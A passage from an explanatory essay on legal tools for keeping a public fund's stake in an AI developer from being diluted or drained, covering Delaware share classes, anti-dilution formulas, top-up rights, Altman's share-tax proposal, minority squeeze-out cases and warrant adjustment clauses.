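When a company closes down or is sold, creditors are normally paid first, then any preferred shareholders, then common shareholders. Super-junior shares would come after all of them. For example, they might pay nothing until the company had paid its other shareholders $10 trillion, and then receive 10 percent of every payout after that. If the company paid out $30 trillion over its lifetime, the public would get $2 trillion. Investors would think such large payouts unlikely, so the shares would be worth little at first and the company's owners would give up little by issuing them.

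The Delaware Code allows a company to create classes of shares with almost any special rights or limits, as long as it sets them out properly. Justice Holland of the Delaware Supreme Court described this as "considerable latitude". The rights can also depend on an outside event, such as payouts passing $10 trillion, if the charter makes clear how the event affects them. Such shares would work much like a windfall clause, except that the trustee would own them from the first day.

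Super-junior equity prevents the buyback that Larks described, because the trustee can refuse to sell. Whether it also prevents dilution depends on how its terms are written. If the class as a whole gets 10 percent of payouts above the threshold, the company can issue any number of common shares without reducing that 10 percent. If each super-junior share gets the same payout as a common share above the threshold, every new common share dilutes it. Under either version, the company could create another class that ranks just ahead and takes most of the windfall, so the trustee would need a veto over such classes.

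The investors' original worry remains, because the public's 10 percent comes out of money that other shareholders would have received. Those shareholders will therefore pay less for their shares. Super-junior equity is much harder to evade than the clause Larks attacked, but it is no more attractive to investors than a cash clause on the same terms.

### Paying to keep up

The traditional protection against dilution is a pre-emptive right, which lets shareholders buy part of any new issue before outsiders can. In Delaware, shareholders have this right only if the charter expressly grants it. Large investors in start-ups usually get a similar right by contract. A standard version appears in NVCA's *Model IRA* (2025), an investors' rights agreement from the National Venture Capital Association, the American trade body for start-up investors. Before the company sells new shares, it must tell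 each "major investor" the number, price and terms. The investor then has 20 days to buy enough to keep its percentage stake.

To stay at 5 percent in the first round of the example, the fund would have to buy 1.25 million of the 25 million new shares, for $125 million. If the developer later reached a value of $500 billion and again sold 20 percent of the enlarged company, the fund would need $6.25 billion to keep its 5 percent. A fund that received its shares as a gift may have no money to buy more, and if it sold some of its shares to pay for new ones, its percentage stake would still fall.

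The right is most useful when the company sells new shares too cheaply. If the 25 million shares sell for $50 each, the fund can buy its part at the same price, and its gain on the new shares exactly offsets the $50 million it loses on its old ones. This works only if the company offers the shares to the fund. The NVCA contract excludes shares for staff and shares sold when the company lists on a stock exchange, and the right ends just before the listing. NVCA also notes that investors often waive the right and negotiate how the shares are divided. The right is then mainly useful for bargaining, and is worth less to a fund without cash.

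Some of the standard wording could be awkward for a public fund. An optional phrase prevents investors from passing the right on to affiliates subject to freedom-of-information laws unless the board agrees, and a government fund may be subject to those laws. Investors also give up their statutory right to inspect the company's books until it lists. Smaller investors can still ask once a quarter how many shares of each class exist, which a public fund would need to know to calculate its own percentage.

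### Adjustments when the price falls

Investors in start-ups usually hold preferred shares, which they can convert into common shares. The number of common shares they get for each preferred share is its original price divided by a "conversion price". At first the two prices are equal, so one preferred share converts into one common share. If the company later sells shares for less, the conversion price falls and each preferred share converts into more than one common share.

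The usual American method is a "broad-based weighted average", according to Bennett, Dorsey and colleagues (2025), in *Venture Capital 2025*. The formula is in NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, a model charter for start-ups:

CP2 = CP1 × (A + B) ÷ (A + C)

- CP1 and CP2 are the conversion prices before and after the new issue.
- A is the number of common shares before the issue, including those that would exist if everyone used their options and converted their preferred shares.
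- B is the number of shares the company would have issued for the same money at the old conversion price.
- C is the number it actually issued.

Suppose the fund's 5 million shares are preferred shares with a conversion price of $100. The company runs into trouble and sells 25 million new shares at $60, raising $1.5 billion. At $100 a share, it would have needed to sell only 15 million shares to raise that amount. The conversion price therefore falls to $100 × 115 ÷ 125, or $92, and the fund's shares now convert into about 5.43 million common shares. The fund then owns 4.3 percent of the company, instead of the 4 percent it would own without the adjustment. The model charter also includes a harsher option, a "full ratchet", which would cut the conversion price to $60 and leave the fund with about 6.5 percent, more than it started with.

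If the company sells the new shares at $150, neither version adjusts the fund's holding, which drops to 4 percent. A successful AI developer is more likely to be in this position. Cravath (2026), a law firm that advises on such deals, reports that the valuations of late-stage start-ups had more than doubled since 2025, mainly because of very large AI deals. Price-based adjustment protects investors who fear that they have overpaid, but it doesn't help a fund keep its percentage as the company grows.

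The formula works well against free shares. If the company gave away the 25 million shares, B would be zero, the conversion price would fall to $80, and the fund would end up with 4.95 percent. But the model charter exempts shares for staff, directors and consultants under an approved plan, with similar exemptions for acquisitions, loans and partnerships. Insiders could receive cheap shares through several of these routes. NVCA notes that some investors want a hard cap on the exempt staff shares, and a public fund has even more reason to want one.

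Other shareholders can also give up the protection on the fund's behalf. In the model charter, a specified majority of the preferred shareholders can waive an adjustment or convert everyone's preferred shares into common shares. Conversion is automatic when the company lists in a large enough offering. In *Greenmont Capital Partners v. Mary's Gone Crackers*, a 2012 Delaware case that NVCA cites, an investor without a veto over conversion tried to stop a conversion and lost. A fund with 5 percent would need its own veto over both waivers and conversions.

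### Free top-ups and who pays for them

The Sanders bill would create a top-up right, which gives its holder free shares whenever the company issues shares to others. The table compares this right with the other protections, assuming in each case that the company starts with 100 million shares, the fund owns 5 percent, and the company issues 25 million more.

| Protection | New shares sold at $150 | New shares sold at $60 | New shares given to staff under an approved plan |
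|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Pre-emptive right | 5%, if the fund pays $187.5 million | 5%, if the fund pays $75 million | 4% |
| Weighted-average adjustment | 4% | 4.3% | 4% |
| Full ratchet | 4% | 6.5% | 4% |
| Top-up right | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The top-up right is the only one that keeps the fund at 5 percent in all three cases without the fund paying anything, but someone else bears the cost. In the earlier example, a company worth $10 billion raises $2.5 billion at a fair price. With a top-up, the fund ends up with 5 percent of $12.5 billion, or $625 million, instead of $500 million. New investors who know about the right will not pay for the extra $125 million. They will offer about $98.70 a share instead of $100, so the cost falls on the founders, staff and earlier investors.

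That $125 million is 5 percent of the $2.5 billion the company raised. The proportion is the same in every round, so a permanent top-up right on 5 percent of the shares works like a 5 percent charge on all the money the company ever raises by selling shares. A developer that raised $100 billion would in effect pass $5 billion to the fund. Investors in each round become existing shareholders in the next and then share the charge, so they resist it from the start. A rival without such a right can raise money more cheaply, which is the same competitive problem O'Keefe and colleagues were trying to solve.

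The cost also rises steeply with the size of the stake. The company must give a holder one free share for every 19 it issues to others to keep the holder at 5 percent, and one for every share it issues to others to keep the holder at 50 percent.

If the fund cares only about the value of its stake, it does not need a permanent top-up, because selling new shares at a fair price does not reduce that value. A narrower right could apply only to shares that the company gives away or sells for less than they are worth. Investors who pay a fair price would then lose nothing, though an independent valuer would have to set that price until the company had a public share price. A fund that cares about its percentage of a future windfall needs the broader right, which it might get for a limited period, such as until the company lists or has raised an agreed sum.

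### Caps and class votes

A Delaware charter must state how many shares the company may issue, and the company cannot exceed that number without changing the charter. Venture investors already use this limit, and NVCA notes that many allow few or no spare common shares.

A cap protects against dilution only until other shareholders vote to raise it. The usual procedure requires a proposal from the board and the support of a majority of all the voting shares, and a holder of 5 percent cannot block it alone. Since 2023, most listed companies have needed only more votes for the change than against it. If holders of 60 percent of the shares vote, just over 30 percent can be enough to approve it.

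In *Salama v. Simon* (2024), a shareholder of Tilray Brands, a cannabis and drinks company, argued that Tilray's charter still required a majority of all the voting power. The court disagreed and applied the easier test. The Delaware Code has contained a rule to the same effect since August 2026. A company that wants the stricter test must clearly opt out of the easier one or require a greater vote than the standard wording does.

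A company can also get around a cap without raising it. Suppose the charter allows 110 million shares and 100 million exist. The company merges every ten shares into one, which leaves 10 million, but keeps the limit at 110 million. The fund still owns 5 percent, but the company can now issue 100 million new shares instead of 10 million. Shareholders as a whole have to approve merging the shares, but the law does not automatically give each class a separate vote on it. A well-drafted cap would therefore fall in proportion whenever the company merged its shares.

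A class vote gives more protection because the fund does not have to outvote everyone else. Delaware law gives each class a separate vote on any charter amendment that would change the number of authorised shares in that class or harm the class's powers, preferences or special rights. This applies even to shares that otherwise carry no votes.

The automatic class vote still leaves large gaps:

- It covers only changes to the number of shares in the holder's own class. If the public has a separate class, the company can authorise more common shares without asking it. If the public holds ordinary common shares, it votes with everyone else who holds them.
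- The charter can switch off the class vote on share numbers.
- It may matter whether the public's shares are a separate class or only a "series" within one. NVCA cites a 2022 case, *Garfield v. Boxed*, in which the court thought that shares named Class A and Class B were probably separate classes and so probably had separate votes.
- Courts read the protected rights narrowly. The law firm Morris James reports that in January 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the right to sue is not one of a class's "powers", so the company in that case could limit it without a class vote.

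New classes of shares can also dilute a public shareholding. Creating a class that ranks ahead of an existing one is not on the list of changes that trigger a class vote. The charter can also let the board design and issue new shares without shareholder approval, and boards have used this power to create shares with extra votes, as Open Casebook's *Stock and Dividends* explains. NVCA considers this "blank check" power unusual for a start-up and omits it from its model charter.

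The public's trustee would therefore do better with an express veto in the charter. The charter could, for example, require the trustee's consent to create any class that ranks ahead of the public's shares, to give insiders shares outside a capped staff plan, or to issue more than an agreed total number of shares. Under Delaware law, a company can remove a clause that requires a larger vote than usual only with that same larger vote. But the clause should refer to the public's class, not to a percentage of all votes. If it required 96 percent approval, a holder of 5 percent would have a veto but would lose it if a funding round cut its stake to 4 percent.

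### New shares every year

Issuing new shares can also build up a public stake. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021), the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an American Equity Fund that would receive shares every year. Companies above a certain size would pay a tax of 2.5 percent of their market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would get a yearly payment in both dollars and shares. (O'Keefe was among the people Altman thanked for reading drafts.)

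If a company issues enough new shares each year to give the fund 2.5 percent of the enlarged total, the other shareholders' combined stake shrinks each year to 97.5 percent of its previous size. After ten years, they own about 78 percent of the company (0.975¹⁰) and the fund owns about 22 percent. The fund would pass 50 percent in the 28th year. These figures assume that the fund keeps all its shares and that the company issues no others. In Altman's plan, citizens would receive some of the shares and could sell them, so the fund would own less.

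Repeated issuance protects the fund well against ordinary dilution. If the company also issued 3 percent a year to staff and investors, the fund would still have about 19 percent after ten years, because each year's new shares would replace most of what it had lost. But repeated issuance is expensive. A developer worth $500 billion would give the fund $12.5 billion in shares in the first year, and after two years it would have given away as much as in a single transfer of 5 percent. Its other owners would still gain if the company grew fast enough. If it grew 10 percent a year, for example, the value of each share would rise by about 7 percent a year.

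Altman therefore wanted the tax to stay well below companies' average growth rate and proposed a constitutional amendment to limit it. The full rate would apply only once the American economy had grown by 50 percent. He estimated that the two taxes together could pay each of 250 million adults about $13,500 a year within a decade, assuming that companies and land doubled in value and then lost 15 percent because of the tax.

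Altman preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise their profits, delay them or move them abroad. Shares also give citizens a reason to want companies to do well. At a Centre for the Governance of AI seminar, *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Altman said that people resent Jeff Bezos getting richer when Amazon's price rises, but would be pleased if they owned a share of Amazon. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, thought it would make little difference in the short run whether people got shares or cash. Over ten or twenty years, he expected people to save more of the shares than they would of the cash, which could build wealth among those who have none.

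Gale liked the aim but worried about how to administer the tax and how people would avoid it. Altman had already accepted that companies might move abroad, stay private, or pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it. For companies that move abroad, he suggested a test based on how much of their revenue comes from America. Private companies with more than $1 billion in revenue could let the tax build up for a limited time until they listed, or eventually pay it in cash.

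Paying in shares may make private companies easier to tax than Altman's plan implies. A company can hand over 2.5 percent of itself without anyone knowing what it is worth, by issuing one new share for every 39 that exist. The difficulty is deciding which class of shares to issue, since a preferred share with a prior claim can be worth much more than a common one.

Altman's plan is a tax, and it works for as long as a government can collect it. A developer could also promise to issue shares every year voluntarily, but the public would then depend on the developer keeping that promise. If it stopped after five years, the public would own about 12 percent of the company, and every later funding round would shrink that percentage. Anthropic's plan contains a weaker version of the same idea. Selling 20 percent of the company in one funding round would cut the fund's block from 5 to 4 percent.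 If the board then chose to add a further 2 percent, the block would rise to nearly 6 percent.

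## How can value be taken from shares without diluting them?

Even if a top-up right kept the public's stake in an AI developer at 10 percent for fifty years, that stake could end up worth nothing. The percentage only determines how shareholders divide what is in the company. The people who run the company can keep profits in it, pay themselves first, or move its best assets elsewhere.

If a founder owns 70 percent of a developer's shares, outside investors own 20 percent and a public fund owns 10 percent, the founder elects the directors and wins any ordinary vote. The fund must rely on the duties that directors and controlling shareholders owe the other shareholders, its right to a fair price if someone forces it out, and any special votes the charter requires. Delaware judges have defined the limits of these protections, mostly in disputes over much smaller companies.

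### Profits that never arrive

The simplest method is to pay no dividends. Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties of care and loyalty, but judges usually start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted in good faith and on good information. As Laster (2011) explains in *Reis v. Hazelett Strip-Casting Corporation*, a decision under this rule stands if it has any rational purpose. Keeping profits to build data centres clearly has a rational purpose, and a developer could give that reason every year for decades.

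If a company pays no dividends, its founder goes without them too, which gives the fund some protection. That protection disappears if the founder can take money out as salary, rent or fees. Hazelett Strip-Casting, a family company in Vermont that made metal-casting machines, paid its controlling owner a salary and leased equipment from him. Laster suspected that the family was taking profits this way and making the company look less profitable than it was. A valuer in the case could not say whether the salary and rents were at market rates, and a public fund would know even less.

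Judges look harder at pay that directors set for themselves and normally ask whether it is fair. But if a committee of independent directors sets the founder's pay, the business judgment rule usually applies again.

Insiders can also arrange to be paid before common shareholders. The founder might lend the developer money at a high interest rate, or buy preferred shares that collect most of the price if someone buys the company. Before the software company Trados sold itself for $60 million in 2005, its board adopted a bonus plan that paid managers for a sale even if the common shareholders got nothing, as Laster recounted in a later opinion. According to that opinion, which is on the Delaware Courts site, one group of venture investors in Trados could veto charter changes, new shares, dividends, buybacks, changes to the number of directors and any change of control. Even a veto that broad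 would not stop a loan from the founder, or a cheap licence to a company the founder owns.

### Forcing the minority to sell

The Hazelett case was about a buyout. Bill owned 800 of the company's 1,150 shares, and his brother Dick owned the other 350. Dick died in 2002 and left his shares to 169 people, most of them current or former employees. Ginette Reis, who had spent her career cleaning for the company, was due two shares.

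Bill wanted to keep the company in the family. In 2004 the company offered Dick's estate $1,500 a share. Bill later said of the figure that he "just pulled it out of the air". He told employees that they could not realistically expect dividends and that the family intended never to sell. When the estate hesitated, the board merged every 400 shares into one. That left Bill's family partnership with two whole shares and the estate with seven eighths of one. The company did not issue fractions of a share, so it paid the estate cash, at $1,595 for each original share.

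Laster applied "entire fairness", Delaware's strictest standard of review, which required the people behind the deal to prove that both the bargaining and the price were fair. They failed on both. Nobody had bargained for the minority shareholders, and Laster valued each original share at $3,980, about two and a half times what the company had paid. Damages came to about $1.3 million.

So the law worked, but it took more than five years from the board's decision and depended on an heir with two shares who refused to give up. Of the 169 heirs, 106 had objected to a new appraisal. Dick had expected even less from the law, writing in his will that minority shareholders have "almost no legal rights against a majority".

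Shareholders who object to a merger usually have another protection, called appraisal, which lets them ask a court to set the fair value of their shares without having to prove that anyone did wrong. The court's value can differ from a price that passes a fairness review, because that review accepts any price within a reasonable range. In litigation over the film-processing company Technicolor, the courts found $23 a share entirely fair and still awarded $28.41 in an appraisal. Shareholders have no appraisal right in a reverse split like the Hazeletts'.

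Either way, a judge has to decide what the shares are worth. The two experts in the Hazelett trial valued them at $1,517 and $5,489 each, for a company that had been selling casting machines for half a century. Experts valuing an AI developer could disagree by far more. The public holds its stake largely for the chance of a windfall, and a judge who thinks that chance is remote will add little for it. A founder who expects a breakthrough next year therefore has good reason to buy out the fund this year. If the court finds disloyalty, it can award rescissory damages, which are generally based on the value of the shares at the time of judgment. Those damages would reflect a breakthrough made during the lawsuit, but the founder would keep the gains from one made a year after the judgment.

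A holding of exactly 10 percent is also awkward because a parent company that owns 90 percent of the voting shares can absorb its subsidiary without a shareholder vote. One more share for the fund could keep the parent below that threshold. The fund's shares must also carry voting rights to count towards the total. *Delaware’s High Court Distinguishes Between Statutory Right to Vote on Merger* (Delaware Litigation, 2008) describes a case in which the court rejected a shareholder's argument that preferred shares with a contractual right to consent to mergers should count, which would have left the parent below 90 percent.

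### Vetoes that a merger can bypass

The founder's 70 percent is also enough to change the charter, unless the fund has a class vote. But Delaware's automatic class vote covers only charter amendments, and mergers fall under a different section of the law. A company can therefore get a new charter without that vote by creating an empty subsidiary and merging with it.

Avatex, a company in financial trouble, tried this in 1998. It planned to merge into an empty subsidiary, Xetava, and turn its preferred shares into Xetava common shares. The charter gave one series of preferred shares a veto over any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (Veasey, 1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the deal needed these shareholders' approval because the veto included the last six words. Preferred shareholders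 of Warner Communications had lost an earlier case because their veto lacked those words.

Juniper Financial, a credit-card company, used the same method successfully four years later. The venture firm Benchmark held preferred shares in Juniper with a veto over creating any shares that ranked ahead of them. Juniper needed $50 million, and only its controlling shareholder, a Canadian bank, would provide it. According to *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague* (Noble, 2002), Juniper first considered amending its charter, saw that the veto could stop it, and instead arranged a merger with an empty subsidiary that produced a charter allowing the new senior shares. The stake held by Benchmark's group fell from about 29 percent to 7 percent, and the amount it would collect ahead of common shareholders in a liquidation fell from about $115 million to $15 million. The court refused to stop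 the deal because the veto did not clearly cover mergers. Another clause did mention mergers, but it exempted those with a wholly owned subsidiary.

Juniper had some justification, because it expected to collapse without the money, and Benchmark did not seriously dispute that its shares would then be worth almost nothing. Benchmark also had a pre-emptive right to join the new investment. A public trustee with an unlimited veto could block a rescue like this one or demand a high price for allowing it, so investors will resist a broad veto.

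Still, the gap itself is easy to fix. The public's veto should name mergers, conversions, share combinations and moves to another jurisdiction. In one case that Noble discusses, the phrase "or otherwise" was not enough on its own. Even naming mergers leaves gaps. Paul, Weiss' *Effectuation or Alteration* (2012) reports that the veto in the Mary's Gone Crackers dispute named mergers but did not cover the automatic conversion.

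### Changing the law behind the shares

A company can also move its legal home to a state or country with weaker shareholder protections without moving its offices or staff. Shareholders usually have to approve the move, but the founder has enough votes to win. Even if the new charter repeats the old one word for word, the fund could have less protection, because fiduciary duties and appraisal rights come mostly from the law where the company is incorporated.

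The threat of leaving can have a similar effect. In March 2025, Delaware changed its rules on controlling shareholders after some companies considered moving. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), the change was widely seen as an effort to win them back. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the change for the state, also mentions the fees Delaware collects from companies.

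Before the change, courts normally reviewed a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder for entire fairness. Approval by either a committee of independent directors or a majority of the minority shareholders only shifted the burden of proof to the person suing. The controller needed both approvals to avoid the review.

Under the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), either is now enough to give most deals a "safe harbour", meaning protection from lawsuits. The committee must have the power to reject the deal and at least two members, each of whom the board has judged disinterested. It must act in good faith and without gross negligence. If the company is listed and a director meets the stock exchange's independence test, a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show that the director is not disinterested. The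 fact that the controller nominated the director is not enough.

Buyouts that take a company private still need both approvals or a fair price. A founder can therefore take value from the public more easily by licensing away the model than by buying out all the minority shareholders.

The definition of such a buyout also seems to leave a gap. For an unlisted company, it covers deals that remove all or substantially all of the disinterested shareholders' shares. Suppose the developer has 100 million shares, of which the founder owns 70 million, one investor owns 20 million and the fund owns 10 million. If the company merged every 20 million shares into one, the investor would have one share and the fund would have half a share, which the company could pay cash for and cancel. Because this would remove only a third of the disinterested shares, a committee's approval alone might protect the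 deal.

The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the amendments in February 2026. The plaintiff, Thomas Rutledge, had challenged a $117 million asset purchase between Clearway Energy and its controlling shareholder, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. The amendments also cover older deals, except those already in court by 17 February 2025. A fund that accepted shares in 2024 because of Delaware's strict review would have lost part of that protection without any vote by the company.

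Later rulings show the strength and limits of the safe harbours. The National Law Review reports that in *Ayers v. Foley*, a shareholder challenged higher pay for a company's directors and a $50 million equity grant to its founder and chairman, who owned 3.6 percent of the company. *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144* (Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court applied the new presumption of independence for the first time and dismissed the claims in June 2026.

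In August, the court refused to apply the safe harbours to the cash takeover of Whole Earth Brands. LAW.co's *Seetal Dodiya v. Michael E. Franklin* (2026) explains that, at this early stage, the court had to treat the board as grossly negligent and the shareholder vote as poorly informed. But Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* notes that the court still dismissed the claims against the five outside directors, because the charter protected them from damages for carelessness. Only the claims against the chief executive and the executive chairman remain.

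### A model licensed to a sister company

Suppose the founder of the AI developer also owns all of a sister company. The developer licenses its best model to the sister company for $1 million a year, although an outside customer would pay $1 billion. The developer loses $999 million a year. The founder bears 70 percent of that loss, about $699 million, but gains the whole $999 million through the sister company, for a net gain of about $300 million. The public fund loses about $100 million a year, although it still owns 10 percent of the developer.

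The fund would have to sue on the developer's behalf, in what is called a "derivative" suit, rather than sue directly for its $100 million. McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Overrules Prior Precedent Regarding Stockholder Dilution Claims* explains that Delaware judges decide which kind of suit applies by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive any money recovered. Here the answer to both questions is the developer. The fund must first ask the directors to sue, or show that asking would be futile. If it wins, the money goes to the developer, which the founder still controls and which may never pay a dividend.

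The founder could also end the suit by buying out the fund. Hogan Lovells' *Brookfield Asset Management Inc. v. Rosson* recounts how TerraForm Power sold new shares to its controlling shareholder, Brookfield, in 2018 for what other shareholders considered too little. Those shareholders sued, and Brookfield then bought all the remaining shares and argued that they had lost the right to continue. In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that such dilution claims belong only to the company, overruling an earlier case that had let shareholders also sue for themselves. Fenwick's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Dilution Claims Against a Controller Are Solely* notes that shareholders typically lose derivative claims, which they bring on the company's behalf, once a buyer has acquired all the shares. The fund would have to start a new case to argue that the buyout price should include the value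 of its lawsuit.

If the derivative suit goes ahead, the fund can claim that the founder and the directors broke their duty of loyalty. Because the licence is not a buyout, the founder can block the claim with approval from either the disinterested shareholders or a committee of two directors. The fund holds only 10 of the disinterested shareholders' 30 percent, so the investors could outvote it. The committee's approval would be even easier to get. A fee of $1 million might be too blatant for any committee to approve in good faith, so a careful founder would set it at $400 million and hire a valuer to defend the figure. That figure would be hard to disprove if nobody had ever sold a similar licence.

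The fund also needs evidence. A shareholder can demand company records, but must have a proper purpose, describe the records with reasonable precision, and show that they relate specifically to that purpose. These conditions are hard to meet if the fund has only heard rumours of a licence. The 2025 amendments narrowed the list of records a shareholder can demand.

| Record | Can the fund inspect it? |
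|---|---|
| Board and committee minutes about the licence | Yes |
| Papers that the directors received before approving it | Yes |
| Directors' independence questionnaires | Yes |
| The developer's annual accounts for the past three years | Yes |
| The licence itself | Yes if the directors received it with their papers; otherwise only under narrow exceptions |
| Emails between the founder and the directors | Usually not before a lawsuit, unless they were among the board's papers |
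| The sister company's accounts | No, because the developer does not own or control the sister company |

A fund that has signed the standard start-up investors' contract may get none of this until the company goes public. A director has much wider access to the company's records. The right to appoint directors could therefore be worth more to the fund than a few extra percent of the stock. OpenAI's nonprofit has this right through its special voting shares.

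The fund would be in a much better position if the charter required its consent before the developer transferred or licensed models, chips or staff to any company connected with the founder. The 2025 amendments do not protect a deal that breaches the charter. The fund could also argue that the founder had violated the fund's right to vote, which should let it sue in its own name and avoid the problem in the Brookfield case.

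It would still have to act quickly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware's Revised DGCL § 144* (2026) observes that shareholders usually investigate before they sue, so the deal may be complete by the time they reach court. Someone who asks a Delaware court to halt a deal must also post a bond to cover the other side's losses if the order was wrong. The judge can set a nominal amount, but for a licence worth $1 billion a year the founder would ask for much more. A court can cancel the licence afterwards, but by then the sister company may have copied the model and hired the people who built it.

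## What do warrants and other contingent securities guarantee?

A developer that refuses to give the public 100 million shares might still grant it warrants to buy that many. The company's owners then give up nothing unless the shares become far more valuable, and by that point the owners are much richer. On the day of signing, the public gets a claim that has value in roughly the same futures as a windfall clause. But warrant holders are not yet shareholders, and much of the law that protects shareholders does not protect them.

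### How a warrant pays

Four terms determine most of what a warrant is worth:

- The strike price is what the holder pays for each share.
- The expiry date is the last day on which the holder can buy.
- A trigger is a further condition, such as annual profits above 1 percent of world output. Many warrants have none, because a high strike price does a similar job.
- The adjustment clause changes the strike price and the number of shares when the company splits or otherwise alters its shares.

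Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has 1 billion shares and gives a public fund 100 million warrants with a strike price of $1,000. The shares are worth $500 each, so nobody would use the warrants yet. Investors call such warrants "out of the money". If the company later becomes valuable enough for the fund to exercise them, it receives the strike money and creates the new shares. Each share is then worth

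share value = (V + MK) ÷ (N + M)

where V is the value of the company's equity before the exercise, N is the number of existing shares, M is the number of warrants and K is the strike price.

If V is $2 trillion, the fund pays in $100 billion. The company is then worth $2.1 trillion and has 1.1 billion shares, each worth about $1,909. The fund gains about $909 on each share it buys, or about $91 billion. If the company had instead issued the fund 100 million free shares at the start, they would be worth about $182 billion.

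The warrants pay one eleventh of the company's value above $1 trillion, while the free shares are worth one eleventh of its total value.

| Value of the company's equity | 100 million warrants pay | 100 million free shares are worth |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $45 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $91 billion |
| $2 trillion | $91 billion | $182 billion |
| $10 trillion | $818 billion | $909 billion |

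Once the company is worth more than $1 trillion, the gap between the warrants and the shares stays at $91 billion. That gap matters less as the company grows, so in a true windfall the warrants are worth nearly as much as the shares.

Warrants are also much cheaper to grant than free shares. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that the company reaches $2 trillion and otherwise expect it to be worth about $333 billion. Leaving interest aside, the company is worth $500 billion today. The free shares would cost its owners $45 billion and the warrants about $9 billion. The public would receive only a fifth as much value from the warrants, but a board can defend them more easily because the public gains only after every other shareholder has doubled their money. OpenAI included a warrant in what it gave its nonprofit in 2025.

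A fund without $100 billion in cash could still exercise the warrants if the contract allows "net exercise", in which the company withholds enough shares to cover the strike price. The fund would receive about 47.6 million shares instead of 100 million. They would be worth the same $91 billion, but the fund would own 4.5 percent of the company instead of 9.1 percent, so calling such warrants a 9 percent stake overstates them.

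### Splits, dividends and spin-offs

Companies often split their shares to lower the price of each. In a two-for-one split, shareholders get a second share for each one they own, and each share is worth half as much, so the total value of their holdings doesn't change. A warrant holder, however, can lose everything if the warrants don't adjust for the split. If the developer worth $2 trillion splits its 1 billion shares into 2 billion, each is worth $1,000, which is exactly the strike price, so the fund's warrants pay nothing instead of $91 billion. An adjustment clause would prevent this by turning the 100 million warrants at $1,000 into 200 million at $500, which would again pay $91 billion.

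Other ordinary transactions have similar effects. The table starts from the same $2 trillion company in each case.

| What the company does | What the warrants pay without an adjustment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $91 billion |
| Splits each share into two | Nothing |
| Pays its shareholders $1 trillion in cash | Nothing |
| Gives its shareholders a subsidiary worth $1 trillion | Nothing |
| Merges every five shares into one | $600 billion |

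As the last row shows, the fund can still buy 100 million shares at $1,000 each after the merger of shares, even though the company then has only 200 million. Farrell Fritz's *Warrants and Reverse Splits* (2002) describes a case in which New York's highest court took this literal approach. The company had merged its shares five to one, and its warrant had no clause for that event. A gap in the contract can therefore favour either side, but the company chooses whether to split or merge its shares.

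Paul Lohnes lost out when a company split its stock but did not adjust his warrant. In February 1998, a trust of which he was a trustee leased space to XCOM Technologies, and as part of the deal XCOM gave him a warrant to buy 100,000 shares at 30 cents each. Level 3, a communications company, soon bought XCOM and converted the warrant into one for 8,541 of its own shares. That July, Level 3 split its stock two for one. Lohnes noticed about three months later and asked for 17,082 shares, but Level 3 gave him only 8,541.

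In *Lohnes v. Level 3 Communications, Inc.* (Selya, 2001), a federal appeals court sided with the company. The warrant's adjustment clause listed five events: a capital reorganisation, a reclassification of the shares, a merger, a consolidation, and a sale of substantially all the company's shares or assets. Lohnes argued that a stock split was a kind of reorganisation or reclassification. The court found that neither term could reasonably be read to include a split, and it treated the list as complete. It also held that Level 3 had no duty to warn him personally, although he could have avoided the loss by exercising the warrant before the split. Ten months before its deal with Lohnes, XCOM had given someone else a warrant with more than six pages of protective terms, which expressly covered splits.

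Lohnes still received 8,541 shares. The public would be worse off, because its strike price would be high by design, and even one stock split could push the share price below it.

Spin-offs are probably the larger danger for a claim on an AI company. Selya discusses a 1981 New York case in which the industrial company LTV planned to give its shareholders all the shares of a subsidiary. Holders of bonds convertible into LTV shares asked for an adjustment and lost, because the court did not regard the spin-off as a capital reorganisation. A developer could spin off its AI laboratory in the same way, and a fund with badly drafted warrants would keep only the right to buy shares in the remaining company.

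The warrant contract can be drafted to prevent all of these problems. A sample clause on Law Insider, a site that collects contract wording, adjusts warrants for share dividends, splits, share mergers and reclassifications. A public fund should also ask for adjustments for large cash dividends and spin-offs, and for a general duty to preserve the warrants' value, with an independent expert deciding how. The contract should also require the company to keep enough authorised shares in reserve. Otherwise, its charter might not allow it to issue the new shares when the fund exercises its warrants.

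### Rights that exist only in the contract

Even a warrant with a working adjustment clause can be ended early for little money. United Artists, an American cinema chain, granted seven-year warrants with a strike price of $10 when it restructured its debts. The investor Philip Anschutz, who controlled the company, took about two thirds of them, and former lenders took the rest. The lenders said they had been reassured because Anschutz held identical warrants.

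In 2002 he exchanged his United Artists shares and warrants for shares and warrants in a new company, Regal Entertainment, receiving 1.1265 for each one he gave up. Regal sold shares to the public that May at $19, which made each United Artists share in the exchange worth about $21.40. The lenders could not take part in the exchange. In August, Regal used its stake of more than 90 percent in United Artists to absorb the company, paying $14 a share in cash. The lenders then received $4 for each warrant, although the warrants had years left before they expired.

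The lenders lost in *Aspen Advisors LLC v. United Artists Theatre* (Holland, 2004). Their contract promised them whatever ordinary shareholders got in a merger, which was $14 a share. Shareholders who thought the price was too low could have asked for an appraisal, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that this right belongs only to people who have paid the strike price and become shareholders. The court also refused to read a right to join Anschutz's exchange into the contract, because the lenders had not bargained for one. They would have benefited from a higher price only if the shareholders had won it for everyone in a class action.

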